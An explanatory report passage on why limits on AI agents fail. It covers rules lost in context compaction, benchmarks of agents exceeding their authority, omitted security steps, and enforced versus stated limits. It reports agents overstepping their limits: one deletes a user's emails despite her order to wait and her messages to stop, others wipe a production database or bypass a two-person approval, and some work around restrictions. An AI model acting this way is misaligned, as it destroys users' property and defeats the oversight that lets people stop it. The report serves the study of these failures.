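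A verifier also can't determine whether a result is interesting or what it means. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Quanta Magazine reports on another AI discovery, an object that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. A formal proof made mathematicians confident that the object exists, but one of them said the work of understanding the original proof had "just begun".

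*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can use a verifier both to train a model and to choose among its attempts. But the two kinds of task overlap. Searching for a proof is open-ended in the everyday sense, because nobody can list the steps in advance, yet the result is verifiable. Recent successes in mathematics suggest that models can handle unscripted work when a reliable test exists. They are weaker evidence about work such as planning a company's strategy, where people may disagree about the result for years.

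### What happened on the way

A check on the result doesn't limit what the agent does to get it. A Lean certificate is equally valid whether the agent found the argument itself, copied it from someone's private notes or broke into other computers to speed up its search.

A 2026 dispute shows the difference between checking a proof and checking how it came about. OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes give infinite speeds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken on the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations. As Scientific American explains, the Lean certificate all but guarantees that the proof is correct. But it does not help decide who is right about how OpenAI came to work on the problem.

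A check can also reject a bad proposal too late to prevent harm. An invalid proof does no harm before Lean rejects it, but AlphaEvolve has to run a program to score it. Without a sandbox, that program could delete files or send messages during the test. Systems that run proposals to test them therefore need limits on the agent's actions as well as a check on its results.

Those limits may hardly restrict research in mathematics. An agent can look for a proof with only a text file and a proof checker, though access to published papers would help. An agent that develops new medicines eventually has to mix chemicals and test them on living things to find out whether its ideas work. Those experiments need their own limits, which may prevent some discoveries.

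## When do limits fail to make behaviour predictable?

A limit that rules out some discoveries, or some good hotels, is worth having only if it prevents the accidents it was meant to prevent. Some limits fail because they are only instructions, or because they cover what an agent does but not what it fails to do. Others fail because permitted actions combine to produce a forbidden result, or because something has changed since people set the limit.

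### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026), but the agent began deleting emails. Over about three minutes she sent it a series of messages from her phone, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept going until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

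Accounts of the damage differ. *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, while *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 200 emails were lost.

Yue blamed compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run gets too long, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The agent had worked well on her small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. She called this a "rookie mistake", according to Fortune (2026). But Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files.

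Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored her when she messaged it to stop during the deletions.

### Rules that exist only as text

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the case in 100 simulated sessions. They told an agent not to act until the user said so, and compacted each conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens. The simulated user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the compaction summary kept the rule, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) where the summary dropped it. When the user repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions.

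*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the agent could see a rule and whether it could break it. Five models did six kinds of simulated work, such as sorting a mailbox, and could always finish without breaking the rule. The table gives the percentage of runs in which they broke it, with 300 runs in each cell.

| | Rule visible | Rule missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action impossible | 0 | 0 |
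| Forbidden action possible | 9.3 | 55.0 |

The first row is zero by definition, because Ying and colleagues counted only forbidden actions that took effect. But an enforced limit does stop forbidden actions from taking effect, whether or not the agent still has the rule in its context.

In ten other kinds of work, agents under pressure to finish broke the missing rules in 62% of 250 runs. When the researchers restored the rules, the agents broke none of them in another 250 runs. That result doesn't guarantee that agents will always follow visible rules, since they broke about one in eleven in the first experiment.

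Spending limits can disappear in the same way. In tests reported in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), seven models never made a purchase above a 100-dollar limit while they could see it, but did so in 43% of runs after compaction. Across five organisation-specific rules, the average violation rate rose from zero to 50%. It rose by only 6 percentage points for general safety norms, such as not destroying a live database, which models often follow without being told. The local rules that users most need to state are therefore the most at risk. Chen's summaries were deliberately very short, which made losing a rule more likely. Putting the rule in the system message, which the harness did not compact, prevented the increase.

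Losing rules in compaction may matter less in everyday work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined coding sessions in which a rule became relevant again after compaction. Agents broke 7 of 24 rules that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of 137 that it had kept (19%), a difference that could be due to chance. The 19% is also worrying, because those rules were still in the summary.

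### Going beyond the request

Users leave many limits unstated. In a case collected by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a benchmark from 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their authority. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, what counted as finishing the task, and which actions would overstep the instruction. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to make 286 tasks, in each of which the agent could overstep but did not have to.

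The tasks used 14 kinds of pressure. Five came from the user's own instructions or settings, such as a vague request or an old instruction that no longer applied. The other nine came from the agent's surroundings. For example, the permitted route might take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or someone without authority might call an action urgent. Only two of the 14 were attacks, in which an attacker planted an instruction or a forged permission. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped less often under attack (17.6%) than under ordinary pressure (23.5%).

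The researchers tested four models in three harnesses, with low and high reasoning effort. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Tasks completed | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7 | 17.0 | 13.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 | 16.2 | 19.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8 | 24.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1 | 19.7 | 19.6 |

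Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, there was no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping. This is weak evidence on whether more capable agents overstep more or less, because three of the four models completed nearly every task. More reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol overstep less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstep more, but made almost no difference overall.

Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one of them. They based every task on a case in which an agent had overstepped, and added pressure to do it again, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. But they counted only the overstepping actions they had listed beforehand, and they set a five-minute deadline for each run, so they could have missed oversteps that emerge only in longer work.

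Overstepping was also partly predictable. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every combination, and 75.7% of runs finished the task without overstepping. If every run had the same independent chance of doing so, all three would succeed about 43% of the time. All three actually succeeded 63.6% of the time, so the failures were concentrated in particular tasks and combinations. Developers can look for these and add enforced rules there.

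Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, but this doesn't show that asking prevents overstepping. The simulated user refused every forbidden action the agent proposed, whereas the people in Yan's experiment approved many. In 68% of the runs where the agent both overstepped and asked the user something, it overstepped before it first asked.

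### What the agent leaves undone

Suppose the Lisbon agent reserves two hotels while it compares them, then doesn't cancel the one it rejects. That hotel later charges the parents for not turning up, even though the agent had permission to make both reservations and paid nothing above the limit.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, call a missing step of this kind an unfulfilled obligation when safety depends on it. In one example, an agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The feature passed its tests, so the agent stopped without writing the check that rejects expired sessions. As a result, someone with an old login could still get in.

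Of the GLM-5.3 coding runs that produced working software, 80.8% failed the security tests. The researchers used a language model to identify the causes from the records, and it found missing steps in 56.9% of all the runs and forbidden actions in 30.0%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.6% and 33.5%. Some runs had both problems, and the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, an agent that leaves out a check for expired sessions has also written a login system that wrongly accepts them, which sounds more like a forbidden action.

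Missing steps are hard to detect because they leave no entry in the record. On 120 runs that each lacked at least one required step, the best of 14 existing models found 49% of the missing steps. No model listed the missing steps completely and correctly for more than 10% of the runs. Five of the stronger models found an average of 43% of the missing steps when the agent had taken at most four actions since the first missing step became necessary, and 25% when it had taken more than 16.

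Feng and colleagues trained a small model to list missing steps and had it review a coding agent's work when the agent first tried to stop. With these reminders, the share of 186 tasks that the agent completed both correctly and securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, while the share with working code barely changed. Asking the agent to recheck its own work for safety problems raised the correct and secure share to only 8.1%. Even with the trained reviewer, 22 of the 50 working solutions were insecure.

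A monitor can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, but it can stop an agent from declaring a task finished before it is. The Lisbon harness could keep the task open while the parents have two hotel reservations for the same night. This works only for steps that somebody thought to list, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever finish.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

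Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The Lisbon agent might have access to the parents' email to find booking confirmations, and to a browser to compare hotels. With both, it could reset the password to their airline account and spend their points. Nobody is likely to check every combination by hand, since 20 tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Removing just one forbidden pair from Muruaga's harness let two-fifths of the attempted data thefts succeed.

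A single permission can also be broader than people realise. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe how a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine job and used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed its holder to delete production data.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Its job was to fix a bug, and it decided to delete and recreate the whole environment. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to live systems, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass this rule.

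PocketOS and Amazon both had real access controls, not just instructions. The controls failed because they allowed more than people intended.

### Limits that stop fitting

An agent's behaviour can drift over a long run. A Claude agent ran an office vending business with the goal of making a profit. Over three weeks, customers persuaded it to cut its prices to zero, give away stock and buy a live fish, and the business went broke. A harness that blocked sales below cost would have prevented the giveaways, however persuasive the customers were.

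Permissions can also outlast their purpose. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning content from more than 20,000 once-public software repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The Lisbon agent might still have the parents' card details a year after the trip. Enforcing a limit doesn't help if the limit still allows what people no longer want, so permissions need expiry dates.

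Replacing one component can change an agent's behaviour even if the rules stay the same. Chen tested whether the model that wrote the summaries mattered more than the model that acted on them. With GLM-5.1 in both roles, the agent broke 7% of the organisation-specific rules. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the summaries and GLM-5.1 acted on them, the agent broke 53%. Chen ran each combination only 15 times, but the difference is large. A company that switched to a cheaper model for its summaries might not think to retest its spending rules.

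### How often do these failures happen?

Nobody has good figures for everyday use. The closest are from a study by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping categories. They counted an incident as high-autonomy if the agent took the lead and the user mostly delegated, approved or watched. These are the categories closest to failures of limits.

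| What went wrong | All 695 incidents | 242 high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 36 |
| People saw the problem too late to prevent the effect | 60 | 54 |
| Its behaviour drifted over repeated use | 56 | 13 |
| Its permissions spread beyond their original purpose | 44 | 28 |
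| Attempts to stop it or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |

Going beyond the user's request was the most common of the 12 categories. But some of the incidents involved chatbots and image generators, and the counts include only what people noticed and reported. None of the categories is specifically about steps an agent left out, so the study doesn't measure how common those are. Databases of failures also leave out cases where a limit worked.

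### Stated and enforced limits

These failures may have happened because many of the limits were only stated, not enforced. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against its other instructions, so the prohibition isn't "a boundary it cannot cross". This explanation is more hopeful than concluding, as some people would, that unpredictability comes back whatever limits we set.

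The hopeful explanation fits the inbox case well. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent could still have done everything she asked if the harness had withheld the delete command until she approved. She regained control by shutting down the agent's processes, which didn't depend on the agent obeying her. The explanation also fits the experiments on compaction, where agents often broke rules that were missing from their context but could never take actions that the environment blocked.

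Limits can fail because nobody thought of a rule that was needed. This seems to explain the PocketOS and Amazon incidents, where access controls existed but permitted the damage, and the missing steps in the study by Feng and colleagues. Open-ended work makes it harder to think of every rule. Gaps become more dangerous if agents look for them. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its models took unintended actions on real websites, they had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

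Still, these incidents don't show that agents can break an enforced rule that covers everything they can do. The Kiro incident comes closest, but Kiro could bypass the approval rule because of the access it had inherited. An enforced rule remains dependable for the actions it covers, even if the agent is otherwise erratic.
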